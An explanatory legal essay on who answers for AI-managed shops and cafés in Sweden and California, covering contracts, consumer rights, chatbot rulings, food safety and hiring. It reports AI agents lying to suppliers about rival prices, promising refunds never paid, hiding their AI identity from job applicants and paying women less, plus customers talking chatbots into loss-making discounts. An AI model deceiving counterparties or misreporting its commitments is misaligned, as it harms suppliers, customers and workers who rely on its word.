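Suppose Mona falsely tells a real coffee roaster that a rival has offered SEK 100 a kilo, as the AI agent in the vending-machine simulation lied to its suppliers. The roaster cuts its price from SEK 120 to SEK 105 a kilo and sells the café 200 kilos, for SEK 3,000 less than at the original price.

Under section 30, the roaster could escape a contract that the buyer obtained by fraud. If the buyer told a relevant lie, the buyer must prove that it did not cause the deal. But fraud requires dishonest intent, which is hard to find if no human knew about the claim. Section 33 raises a similar problem, because it depends on what the buyer must have known. Section 36 does not require knowledge, so a court could use it to restore the price of SEK 120 or release the roaster from further deliveries without deciding whether a language model can lie. Once the roaster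 has complained, the company's humans know about the claim and cannot plead ignorance if they keep ordering at the lower price.

The roaster would have an easier case under American law, which usually allows a party to cancel a contract over a false statement that was important to the deal, even if whoever made the statement believed it. California also treats a false statement made firmly as fact as deceit if the speaker had no reasonable grounds for believing it, which can lead to damages. A company whose software invents price quotes would struggle to show it had such grounds.

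Buyers often bluff, and a vague remark that coffee is cheaper elsewhere would rarely undo a contract. But if the AI manager names a competitor and an exact price, the roaster can check the claim and may reasonably rely on it. The agent builder could prevent most false claims of this kind by letting the AI manager quote a rival's price only when it attaches the rival's written offer.

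## What customers can enforce

A customer who buys a sandwich at the café has stronger legal protection than the bakery that supplied the bread. Svensk författningssamling's *Konsumentköplag* (2022), the Swedish Consumer Sales Act, gives consumers rights that a seller cannot take away by contract. The Act covers food, according to *The Consumer Sales Act*, a guide for companies from Konsumentverket (the Swedish Consumer Agency). The seller is the operating company, even if no human there chose the goods or set the price.

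### Faulty goods

Goods must match the contract and anything the seller, or someone speaking for it, said about them before the sale. Suppose an AI manager tells a customer over the shop's handset that a mug can go in the dishwasher, and it cracks in the first wash. The mug is faulty even if nothing else is wrong with it. The company avoids liability if it proves that it corrected the statement before the sale, that the statement made no difference to the purchase, or that someone else made it and the company neither knew nor should have known. A shop could use the last exception if its supplier exaggerated in an advertisement, but could hardly use it for statements by its own AI manager.

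The customer can choose between repair and replacement, unless the choice is impossible or unreasonably expensive. If the company does neither within a reasonable time, the customer can demand a price reduction or, unless the fault is minor, cancel the purchase. The company is liable for faults that were there from the start and appear within three years. If a fault appears in the first two years, the company normally has to prove that it was not there from the start. This rule does not apply where it would be unreasonable, as with a cinnamon bun that is stale after a week. A customer who complains within two months of noticing the fault is always in time.

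The customer can also claim compensation for losses without proving carelessness. The company avoids paying only if the cause was outside its control and one it could not reasonably have foreseen or overcome. If an AI manager loses track of an order, the company is unlikely to meet that test, because it installed the AI.

These rights are worth only what the company can pay, and the café was almost out of money in June. If a seller is insolvent, the customer can claim against the business that supplied the goods, to the extent that the seller could have. That helps with a faulty bag of coffee beans but not with a sandwich the café made.

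### Prices in the shop

A wrong price on a shelf does not bind a Swedish shop. Konsumentverket's *Incorrect pricing information* explains that the customer and the shop agree on the price only at the till. If a bun marked SEK 40 costs SEK 50 at the till, the customer can walk away but cannot insist on paying SEK 40. In California, by contrast, section 12024.2 of the Business and Professions Code makes it unlawful to charge more than the price a shop has advertised, posted or quoted. If Luna quotes $18 for a candle, the store cannot charge $24.

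The Price Information Act of 2004 still requires Swedish shops to give accurate and clear prices. Luna's preference for no price tags would be hard to reconcile with that duty, especially because customers could not ask Luna for a price while it was offline. Konsumentverket (2026) has proposed detailed new rules that would apply the same requirements to physical shops and digital sales channels.

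A shop that announces a price cut must state the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days. An AI manager that loses track of its old orders may also lose track of its old prices. Human traders often get this wrong too. Konsumentverket (2025) checked 80 traders and found errors at 30.

The Marketing Act of 2008 forbids misleading marketing, which includes leaving out important information. The law firm CMS notes that advertisers remain fully responsible for AI-generated material. Konsumentverket supervises both Acts, and its head, the Consumer Ombudsman, can ask the Patent and Market Court to forbid a practice under threat of a fine, but customers who want their money back have to seek it elsewhere.

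### Orders by phone and online

Swedish law gives customers no right to return goods they bought in a shop just because they change their minds. For orders by phone, email or website, the Distance Contracts Act of 2005 usually gives the customer 14 days to withdraw without a reason. If the company doesn't tell the customer about this right, the customer gets up to a year longer. The right does not cover goods that spoil quickly, such as fresh sandwiches, or goods made to the customer's specification, such as a cake with a name on it.

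A purchase through the handset on the shop's wall probably counts as an in-store purchase, even though the voice comes from a server, because the customer is on business premises. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2005:59) om distansavtal och avtal utanför affärslokaler* (2022) defines business premises as a fixed or movable place where the trader permanently or usually does business.

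The two doctors who needed two weeks of emails to buy something from Luna would be a closer case in Sweden. The EU directive behind the Act treats a sale as a distance contract if the customer only gathered information in the shop and then negotiated and concluded the deal remotely. Nobody in the shop had the authority to negotiate with the doctors, so they had to do it by email. If the shop regularly sold that way, they might have a right to withdraw.

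A wrong price is riskier by phone than on a shelf, because the call itself can create the contract. Suppose a customer rings the café to order a cake for Saturday, and Mona quotes SEK 350 when the price list says SEK 530. If the customer only asks about the price and comes in later, the price at the till applies. Konsumentverket says a wrong price in an advertisement can entitle a customer to the cost of a wasted trip, and a wrong answer by phone seems similar.

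If the customer orders and Mona accepts, the price is SEK 350 unless the customer should have realised it was a mistake. SEK 350 is a believable price for a cake, so the café loses SEK 180. At SEK 35, the customer should have been suspicious. The café also has to prove that Mona made a mistake. This is easy with a price list, but if Mona sets prices itself and changes them from day to day, a low quote may be the actual price.

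The customer can still cancel the cake before delivery, but may have to compensate the café for ingredients and work. But if Mona calls a customer to sell something, the contract is valid only if the customer accepts in writing after the call.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An AI manager may also misinform customers about their rights. The best-known ruling on such a mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

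Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. An employee told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the normal price and applied within the 90 days. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

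Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That phrase is his, although many accounts attribute it to the airline. Rivers rejected the argument and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

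The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. The damages should have been C$670.88 by the decision's own figures, because two of its sums are wrong by C$10 each, both in the airline's favour.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, even in British Columbia, and Air Canada defended the case poorly. It was represented by an employee, gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and relied on contract terms without producing them. The ruling also depends on Air Canada having been careless, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win under the same rule. The case is good evidence that judges will not treat a chatbot as separate from the company that uses it, though it tells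 us little about how they would rule against a better defence.

### Later rulings and guidance

A German judgment from 12 May 2026 is more useful for Sweden, because both countries' marketing laws implement the same EU directive on unfair commercial practices. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors. The company's chatbot had told someone who asked that the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had that qualification, and offered an appointment.

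Aesthetify offered a much fuller defence than Air Canada. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside contractor had trained it only on accurate texts, and that the public knows AI makes mistakes. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm rejected these arguments and treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial conduct. The company had started the system and could influence it, as it showed after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist.

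The court also found, without citing a survey, that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a human's. This may become less true as people get used to chatbots. The court's better argument was that a company that expected customers to distrust its chatbot would be unlikely to put one on its website. It ordered Aesthetify to stop making the false claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judgment was not final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

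Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes the same position. Its non-binding guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), says that businesses are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built it. It recommends that someone with suitable experience regularly review an agent's refund decisions. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar US court decision as of June.

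### Refunds that never arrive

The AI agent that promised refunds and never paid them did so in a simulation, so no real customer lost money. In a real Swedish shop, a customer's right to a refund would depend first on whether the goods were faulty. Suppose a customer cancels the purchase of a faulty SEK 300 lamp, and the AI manager replies that the refund is on its way. Even without that promise, the company must repay the SEK 300 without undue delay once the customer has returned the lamp or shown that it is in the post. It must also pay interest from the day it received the money.

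If the lamp works and the customer just dislikes it, the right to a refund comes from the AI manager's promise. The company could argue that the AI manager had no authority to offer refunds, but handling complaints is an ordinary part of a manager's job. A promise given for nothing in return is harder to enforce under California law, though a customer who hands back a lamp has given something. A California store that restricts refunds must also display its policy. If it doesn't, customers can generally return non-food goods within 30 days.

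ConsumerAffairs' *To err is human, also chatbotful* reports a real case in Utah in which a home warranty company's chatbot made a similar promise. It assured Robert Brown, whose air conditioner needed replacing, that he would soon receive a cheque for $3,000. Under the Hamm court's reasoning, that assurance was the company's own statement, but the court did not have to decide whether a company must pay what its chatbot promised.

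A Swedish customer who doesn't get the money can complain to ARN, the National Board for Consumer Disputes, for a fee of SEK 150. ARN normally requires the dispute to involve at least several hundred kronor, so most sandwich purchases are too small to qualify. It decides on written evidence, and a promise made over a handset is hard to prove in writing, but the customer can use EU data protection law to ask the company for any recording or transcript it has kept. ARN's decisions are recommendations, so the customer may still have to sue if the company ignores one.

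The customer may also struggle to reach a human. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* notes that EU consumers have no general right to speak to a human instead of a chatbot. If an AI manager repeatedly promised refunds but never paid them, each sum might be too small for a customer to pursue. Konsumentverket would then be the better route, because the Marketing Act also covers how a company treats customers after the sale. The court can forbid misleading conduct without finding that anyone intended it.

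### Customers who manipulate the AI

Anthropic staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss during a test, but customers also try this on ordinary shops. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British company's chatbot to raise a discount to 80 per cent, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the company cancelled. The story comes from a social media post, so the details are uncertain.

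Persistent haggling is not wrongful in itself, and a company that lets software set its prices has to expect it. The British customer's problem was that the chatbot had no authority to give discounts. A customer can reasonably believe that a chatbot may take 10 per cent off, but that belief becomes harder to defend as the discount approaches 80 per cent. Luna does set its store's prices, so a customer who haggled with it would have a better case. The company also could not easily call the low price a slip, because Luna would have agreed to it deliberately.

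If a customer falsely claims to be an employee entitled to free stock, the company is probably not bound by the sale, under the Contracts Act's rule on fraud. The customer may also have committed the crime of fraud. Under Swedish law, this includes giving false information to an automated process in a way that causes a gain for the person giving it and a loss for someone else, even if no human is deceived.

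Some customers take advantage of an obvious fault without lying or haggling. ARN (2023) decided a case in which a discount code meant to take SEK 9,000 off one television worked on a web shop's whole range. After several failed attempts, a customer used it to buy two televisions, a tablet and a laptop for SEK 6,950, about 13 per cent of the normal price. ARN found that he should have realised the price was a mistake. He still kept the goods at that price, because the company could not prove that it had told him about the mistake before delivery, and it did not demand more money until a month later.

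ARN's starting point is that a company must report its mistake before it delivers the goods. At an AI-run web shop, a human might notice the mistake in the few days before delivery, but a vending machine delivers within seconds. An owner who wants to be able to undo bad bargains could require a human to approve large discounts.

### Telling customers that they are dealing with an AI

Nextgov/FCW found in June that the café looks like any other coffee shop from the street, with nothing to show that an AI runs it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them are told they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when the interaction starts, unless this is obvious. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026),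 a company that builds a system for its own use under its own name is also a provider. For the café, that would be Andon Labs. A café owner who licensed an AI manager could leave this duty to its builder.

California's bot law, in force since 2019, is much narrower. It covers only public websites and apps, where it forbids using a bot to communicate with people with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence a vote. A clear disclosure removes the liability, and Andon Market's website advertises an AI owner.

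| How the customer deals with the shop | EU AI Act | California's bot law |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a coffee from a barista | No duty, as the customer does not interact with the AI | Does not apply |
| Speaks to the AI manager through the shop's handset | The AI should identify itself, unless a sign makes it obvious | Probably does not apply |
| Phones or emails from home | The AI should identify itself at the start | Probably does not apply |
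| Chats on the shop's website | The AI should identify itself at the start | Applies if someone intends to deceive |

The AI Act therefore doesn't require a sign on the door for someone who only buys a coffee, and such a sign wouldn't help someone who phones. A sign beside the handset reading "Talk to Mona, our AI manager" might make it obvious that Mona is an AI. But the law firm William Fry, in *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, notes that the guidelines interpret the exception for obvious cases narrowly. It would be safer for Mona to introduce itself as an AI at the start of every call and email, which would also inform suppliers and officials who never see the shop.

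Swedish marketing law could also require a sign if the average customer would not have bought the coffee had they known that an AI ran the café. Some people object to working conditions under an AI manager, but a court would need evidence that this objection affects the average customer's choices.

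## Food safety duties

Food law gives the clearest answer to who is responsible for an AI-run café, because it puts nearly every duty on whoever controls the business. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), the EU's general food law, calls that party the food business operator and defines it as the natural or legal person "responsible for ensuring that the requirements of food law are met" in the business under its control. An AI manager is neither kind of person, so it cannot be the operator, however much of the work it does and whether it is a tool or an agent. At the Stockholm café, the food business operator is the operating company.

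It could be harder to establish who controls a client's café if an agent builder in effect ran it. In its guidance on unregistered food businesses, *Åtgärder när verksamhet inte är godkänd eller registrerad*, Livsmedelsverket advises inspectors to find out who is really behind a business. Inspectors can ban several people at once from running it, but must give particular reasons if someone denies being responsible.

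### Safe food, traceability and recalls

The company must not sell unsafe food, meaning food that is harmful to health or unfit to eat. The ban also covers food it holds for sale, so the company breaches the rule by displaying a spoiled sandwich, even if nobody buys it. Whether food is safe depends partly on what the company tells customers about it, which matters for people with allergies.

Traceability means the company must know who supplied each ingredient and which other businesses it sold food to. It doesn't have to record who bought each sandwich. If a dairy recalls a batch of cheese, the café has to find out whether it bought any. An AI manager that orders by email and saves every invoice should be good at this. But if a barista buys cheese from a supermarket because the AI manager missed an order, the records won't include that purchase unless someone adds it.

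If the company has reason to believe that food it has sold is unsafe, it must immediately withdraw the food and inform the authority. It must also tell customers who may have bought the food, and recall it if nothing less will protect them.

These duties could apply before any human at the company knows about the problem, because the regulation doesn't require a human to have read a complaint. A company that lets software handle all its complaints would struggle to argue that it had no reason to believe them. Suppose two customers email at 11:05 and 11:15 to say that yesterday's chicken sandwich made them ill. Business Today reported in April that Mona worked in cycles of about 30 minutes, so it might not read either email until 11:30. The company could reduce this delay by forwarding any email that mentions illness to a human's phone.

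### Hygiene and the seven steps of HACCP

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 852/2004* (2004) contains the main hygiene rules. The company must register its premises, keep them clean, and run a permanent system based on hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), a method of finding and controlling the points at which food could become dangerous. The table applies the seven HACCP steps to an egg mayonnaise sandwich.

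| Step | Example | What an AI manager can do | What needs someone on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | Bacteria multiply in egg mayonnaise | List the known hazards of each recipe | Notice that staff leave the bowl out |
| Find the critical control points | Cold storage | Suggest them from the recipe | Check where the food actually stands |
| Set limits | At most 8°C | Find and record a suitable limit | Check that the equipment can meet it |
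| Monitor | Two readings a day | Read a connected sensor and send reminders | Put a thermometer in the food, and smell it |
| Correct problems | Discard food that has been too warm | Tell staff to stop selling it | Throw it away |
| Verify the system | Test the thermometer in ice water | Compare the logs with complaints | Do the test |
| Keep records | Temperature log | Store, search and summarise it | Enter true readings |

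An AI manager can do much of the planning and paperwork, including checking suppliers' certificates and comparing deliveries with orders, but it cannot wipe a counter or smell spoiled chicken. A camera might show that a slicer is dirty, but not whether the cloth used to wipe it was clean. Since 2021 the rules have also required staff to clean equipment that has touched an allergen, and check it for visible debris, before using it for food without that allergen.

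False records are a particular risk because a language model can invent a missing temperature, such as 5°C, just as Mona drew a pavement it had never seen. No account suggests that Mona has invented food records. A company could mostly prevent false entries by accepting temperatures only from a sensor or a named member of staff.

The rules seldom specify equipment. Livsmedelsverket's guidance on food crime, *Vad är ett brott mot livsmedelslagstiftningen?*, notes that they use flexible terms such as "adequate" and "when necessary". A company can choose its own methods but must be able to show the authority that they work. The cold plate that Mona bought instead of a fridge could therefore be lawful if readings showed that it kept the sandwiches cold enough.

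Mona's purchases of eggs and canned tomatoes are signs of weak physical judgement, but they don't prove any violation. Nobody could cook the eggs, but they were harmless if they stayed in their boxes. Mona bought the canned tomatoes to solve a real problem, and there is no report that anyone served a spoiled tomato. Still, a person with experience making sandwiches would probably have rejected that solution. An AI manager that makes such mistakes when shopping could also make them in a hazard plan, where they would be harder to spot.

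Food handlers need supervision and instruction or training that suits their work. Whoever is responsible for developing and maintaining the HACCP system needs adequate training in HACCP. A language model may be able to explain the seven steps better than most café owners, but it is doubtful whether that counts as training under a rule written for people. It is safer to give HACCP training to a human who reviews what the AI manager writes.

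In 2021, the European Commission added a duty to maintain a "food safety culture". Management must show commitment and leadership, provide enough resources, and ensure that employees know the hazards and can report problems openly. The company must be able to give evidence of this, in proportion to its size. The evidence from the Stockholm café would be mixed. The baristas felt free to correct Mona, but Mona refused them a proper fridge before it followed their advice about the spoiling sandwiches.

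### Allergen information

Regulation 1169/2011 lists 14 allergens, including gluten, milk, eggs, nuts and mustard. A café must tell customers which of them its unpackaged food contains. Under section 10 of Livsmedelsverket's rules on food information (2014), it can do so in writing or orally. If customers have to ask, the café must make clear how they can get the information, for example with a sign at the counter.

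Section 10 does not require a human to give the answer. NDTV's *From Hiring Baristas To Creating Menu* reports that customers could order from Mona as well as from the staff, so Mona might tell a customer what was in a bun. But Sundbybergs stad, a municipality next to Stockholm, tells food businesses that knowledge about allergens must always be on the premises, even if the cook who made the food is away. The same reasoning applies when the AI manager is offline, so the baristas need an accurate list or the recipes and packaging.

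Inspectors test allergen knowledge by asking the staff. In an example from Livsmedelsverket's *Allmän livsmedelsinformation*, updated in November 2026, an inspector asks which allergens are in a couple of dishes and then checks the answers against the recipes and ingredients. The barista has to answer even if the AI manager wrote the allergen list.

Food businesses run by people often give wrong information about their products. *Samordnat kontrollprojekt* (Svensson and Lindeberg, 2023) reports on 2022 inspections of 2,172 Swedish restaurants and cafés, where inspectors checked two products at each business. A quarter of the businesses gave wrong information about at least one product. For each of milk, eggs and gluten, the information was wrong for more than 100 products. Written information was no more reliable than oral answers. Earlier local inspections in Malmö found errors at 53 per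 cent of businesses in 2020 and 21 per cent in 2021, so the human error rate varies a lot.

An AI manager might keep a more accurate allergen list, because it can compare every recipe with the ingredient list of every product it buys. But the list is correct only if the staff use those products, so ordering errors at an AI-run café are also a safety problem. If Mona misses an order and a barista replaces the usual mayonnaise with one that contains mustard, the list will be wrong.

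### Registration and inspection in Sweden

A Swedish café registers by notifying its municipality, and may open two weeks later, or sooner if the municipality replies sooner. According to *Food businesses*, a guide on the government's company portal Verksamt, the municipality checks only whether the café has to register and whether it has contacted the right authority. An inspector comes later, with or without warning, and more often if the food is risky or the business is large.

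An ordinary café's food permit is normally just a registration, so the one Mona obtained shows that Mona could complete the notification, not that an official had found the kitchen safe.

Replacing Gemini with GPT 5.5 did not require a new registration, because the operator stayed the same. Another company taking over the café would have to notify the municipality even if Mona and all the baristas stayed.

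### Sanctions

Sanction fees cover only a few administrative breaches, such as opening without notifying the municipality. *Förordning om ändring i livsmedelsförordningen (2006:813)* (Svensk författningssamling, 2025) sets the fee for that breach at one per cent of annual turnover, with a minimum of SEK 5,000 and a maximum of SEK 75,000. The café's April sales of about SEK 3,100 a day would come to around SEK 1.1 million a year, making the fee about SEK 11,000. The fee is based on the whole company's turnover, so a company with other business could pay more. If the company doesn't stop the breach, or repeats it within a year, the next fee is twice as large, up to SEK 100,000.

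The municipality can charge the fee without showing that anyone was careless. It must waive the fee if charging it would be unreasonable, for instance because of illness or unforeseeable events, but it cannot reduce the amount. In *När sanktionsavgift inte ska betalas*, Livsmedelsverket lists excuses that should not normally justify a waiver, including forgetfulness, ignorance of the rules, lack of time and poor routines. A company whose AI manager missed the notification would probably have to rely on one of these excuses.

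For most other breaches, inspectors start by ordering the company to change something or forbidding it to sell a product. They can attach a conditional fine (*vite*), which the company pays if it disobeys. In *Administrativa åtgärder*, Livsmedelsverket says that the order should both correct the problem and prevent it from recurring. If an AI manager kept writing faulty menus, the municipality could presumably require a human to approve them. An urgent order can apply immediately, even if the company appeals. But according to Livsmedelsverket, a court cannot impose the fine until the order is final, and the authority must prove that the company disobeyed.

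| Measure | When | Amount or effect | Does anyone have to prove fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction fee | Opening without notification | SEK 5,000–75,000 | No |
| Sanction fee | Taking over a registered business without notification | 0.5% of turnover, SEK 2,500–40,000 | No |
| Order or ban | A breach that the company needs to correct | The company must act or stop | No |
| Conditional fine | Disobeying an order that carries one | The amount in the order | No, but the authority must prove the breach |
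| Temporary closure | A risk serious enough to justify it | Closes all or part of the business | No |
| Criminal penalty | An offence under the Food Act | A fine or, for the more serious offences, up to two years in prison | Yes, intent or carelessness |
| Corporate fine | An offence in the course of business | SEK 5,000–10 million | Yes, a human must have committed the offence |

Closure must be in proportion to the risk to consumers. In *Stängning, återkallande och avregistrering*, Livsmedelsverket calls removing a business from the register a poor way to force improvements, because the company can register again without fixing anything.

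From 1 January 2027, *Lag om ändring i livsmedelslagen (2006:804)* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026) requires a food control authority to report anything it notices that is likely to require action by another control authority. From 2028, Livsmedelsverket can take over particularly extensive or complicated cases of suspected intentional deception from a municipality. Invented temperature logs could lead to such a case, though the authority would need to suspect that somebody intended the deception.

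### A menu that leaves out cashews

Suppose Mona writes a menu that lists gluten and milk as the allergens in a mozzarella and pesto sandwich. It has assumed that the pesto contains pine nuts, which are not among the 14 allergens, but the café's cheap pesto contains cashews, which are. A customer with a cashew allergy asks whether the sandwich contains nuts, and the barista checks Mona's list and says there are none. The customer eats the sandwich, has a reaction and recovers.

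The company has broken the rule on allergen information, whoever wrote the menu. The sandwich was probably also unsafe because the company had told this customer that it contained no nuts, even though most people could eat it without harm. The company must stop selling it under the wrong description and inform the municipality. It won't have to pay a sanction fee, because these fees don't apply to wrong allergen information, but the municipality can ban the sandwich until the information is correct and order the company to check the rest of the menu.

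The municipality can also report the case to prosecutors. Under the Food Act, it is an offence to intentionally or carelessly present food in a way that endangers health or could do so. The case therefore doesn't depend on the reaction, though the reaction makes the mistake harder to dismiss as petty. If someone carelessly caused a bodily injury, prosecutors might use the Criminal Code instead.

Only a human can commit the offence. Livsmedelsverket's guidance on reporting offences, *Åtalsanmälan*, says that criminal responsibility normally falls on the company's top decision-maker unless that person has delegated it. The delegation must be clear, and the recipient must have enough authority and resources. If the delegation is defective, responsibility generally returns to whoever had the power to delegate. Delegating food safety to Mona, an AI manager, would therefore probably leave the responsibility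 with the director.

To convict the director, the prosecutor must still prove intent or carelessness. A director who knew about Mona's earlier mistakes and let it publish unchecked allergen lists would have a weak defence. The director would have a stronger defence if a trained employee had compared every list with the packaging and could remove a dish from sale. If that employee had skipped the check, the prosecutor might consider prosecuting the employee instead. Naming a barista as responsible for food safety, without giving them time or authority, would do little to protect the director.

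The barista who served the sandwich is probably not guilty, because they gave the customer the employer's list and had no reason to doubt it. The case would be different if they had seen cashews on the jar's label or had guessed instead of checking. Helsingborgs stad's *Information om livsmedel som inte är färdigförpackade* (2026) tells cafés that everyone who serves food has a responsibility for its safety, but that the food business operator is answerable for giving customers the right information.

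If nobody was careless, including the director and the barista, there is no offence and so no corporate fine. The company would still have to obey the municipality's orders under food law, which protect later customers.

### The American person in charge

An AI manager clearly cannot serve as the "person in charge" that the United States Food Code requires on the premises during all hours of operation. The federal Food and Drug Administration publishes the code as a model for states and local authorities to adopt. The 2022 edition defines the person in charge as the individual present who is responsible for the operation at the time of an inspection. This person makes sure that employees wash their hands, check deliveries and keep food at safe temperatures, and must normally also be a certified food protection manager, which means passing an accredited exam.

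California's Retail Food Code also requires a person in charge to be present whenever the business is open. A business that prepares or serves unpackaged food that can spoil must have an owner or employee who has passed an approved exam, but that person doesn't have to be there all the time. Andon Market would not need a certified human to sell its tinned seafood, but a café like the one in Stockholm would.

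A capable language model could probably pass the exam, but it would not be an owner or an employee. It also could not be the person in charge, because it is not an individual and is not present, even with cameras and a handset on the wall.

Unlike the American rule, Swedish law doesn't generally require cafés to have a responsible person on site, although it does for serving alcohol. EU law requires supervision of food handlers but doesn't say the supervisor must be in the room, so an AI manager could do part of the supervising as long as the hygiene system worked. The American rule is better suited to AI-run cafés because it ensures that someone is there to smell the food and see a dirty counter, and it costs little where baristas already work on site. California's allergen rules, however, are less strict than Sweden's for small cafés. Since July 2026, the state has required written allergen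 information only from restaurants in chains with at least 20 locations.

An AI-run café in California could comply by naming a barista on each shift as the person in charge. The barista would need real authority over the food, unlike the employee at Andon Market who could not take a payment while Luna was offline. If the fridge failed, the barista would need to be able to throw away the sandwiches without the AI manager's approval.

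## Hiring, directing and dismissing staff

Luna hired the San Francisco store's staff, plans their shifts and wrote their handbook, but The Next Web confirms that their employer is Andon Labs. Luna's instructions therefore count as the company's own, even when they are unlawful.

Section 6c of Sweden's Employment Protection Act of 1982 requires an employer to give a new employee its name and address in writing, along with the main terms of the job, within a week of the first working day. Sources disagree about which company runs the Stockholm café, and a barista's written statement would be better evidence than the café's website.

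In California a worker can have more than one employer. The state's Supreme Court held in *Martinez v. Combs* (2010) that a company that controls a worker's wages, hours or working conditions can be their employer for wage claims. An agent builder might therefore owe a client's staff unpaid wages if its engineers decided how the client's AI manager set pay and shifts, but probably not if it left those settings to the client.

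### Job interviews with an AI

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when an applicant asked. The Next Web quotes Luna as saying that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would deter good applicants. That is a poor reason to withhold the fact, since the applicants it would deter are the ones who most need to know. Withholding it was probably lawful in California, where the bot law covers sales and votes but not job interviews.

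In Sweden, the AI Act's duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI would now apply to such a call. That duty began in August 2026, after Mona had hired the first baristas, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already applied. Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company that collects data from an applicant to explain who is responsible for the data, why the company needs it and how long it will be kept. Article 14 requires similar information when the data comes from someone else, such as a former manager who gives a reference.

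If software alone makes the decision, the company must also disclose this and give meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 15 lets the applicant ask for that information later, with a copy of the data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles actually applied in a form the person can understand, and that providing a formula is not enough.

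A café that uses a language model to screen applicants can read the model's instructions, the CV and the model's notes, but it cannot be certain that any of these show why the model selected one applicant over another. The café could at least state its criteria and the facts it relied on. Its legal position would be stronger if a human had checked that those facts justified the rejection.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Fortune reports that the Stockholm café's AI autonomously posted the job listings, screened CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. If that is accurate, the rejected applicants have a good argument that the company broke this rule.

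The company could rely on an exception if automation was necessary for entering into a contract, if a statute allowed it, or if the applicant had explicitly consented. A café hiring a few baristas would struggle to show necessity, because a human could read the applications in an afternoon. Consent is also doubtful when applicants might lose their chance at the job by refusing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to make the contract exception available even where a human could have made the decision. Under the present text, when a company relies on that exception, applicants can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

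A human signature may not stop a hiring decision from counting as automated. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right because lenders relied heavily on it. A director who approves every name on Mona's shortlist in ten seconds, and never sees the rejected applications, contributes little to the decision.

### Discrimination without a prejudiced human

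Luna rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, citing their lack of retail experience. This was probably lawful, as neither Swedish nor Californian law protects applicants based on what they study. Requiring *recent* retail experience could be different, because it might disproportionately exclude women returning from parental leave. Sweden's Discrimination Act of 2008 forbids such indirect discrimination unless the requirement serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary.

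An employer can breach the Act even if no human was prejudiced. If an applicant shows circumstances that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the employer. A rejected applicant can also demand written details of the successful candidate's education, experience and other merits. An operating company that cannot explain its AI manager's choice will therefore have difficulty defending itself against a discrimination claim.

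Luna's pay decisions are more troubling. According to the magazine Success, the agent set female employees' pay $2 an hour below a male hire's. California's Equal Pay Act forbids paying someone less than a worker of another sex for substantially similar work, even unintentionally. The employer has a defence if a factor such as experience explains the whole difference. Otherwise, a woman who had worked 400 hours could claim $800 in missing wages, the same amount again in damages, and interest. A gap among so few employees is weak evidence of how Luna generally treats women, but the Act can apply to a single pair of workers.

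California's broader employment discrimination statute applies to employers with at least five employees. The store had fewer, but Andon Labs' engineers would also count toward the total. Regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that the statute covers automated decision systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. The store's AI manager lost its own handbook, so it is not a reliable place to store that data.

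The US case *Mobley v. Workday* concerns suppliers of such systems. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. American discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley argues that employers delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday.

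In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, let that argument proceed. She reasoned that, on Mobley's allegations, the software took part in the decisions rather than merely applying the employers' criteria. She rejected his separate claim that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated.

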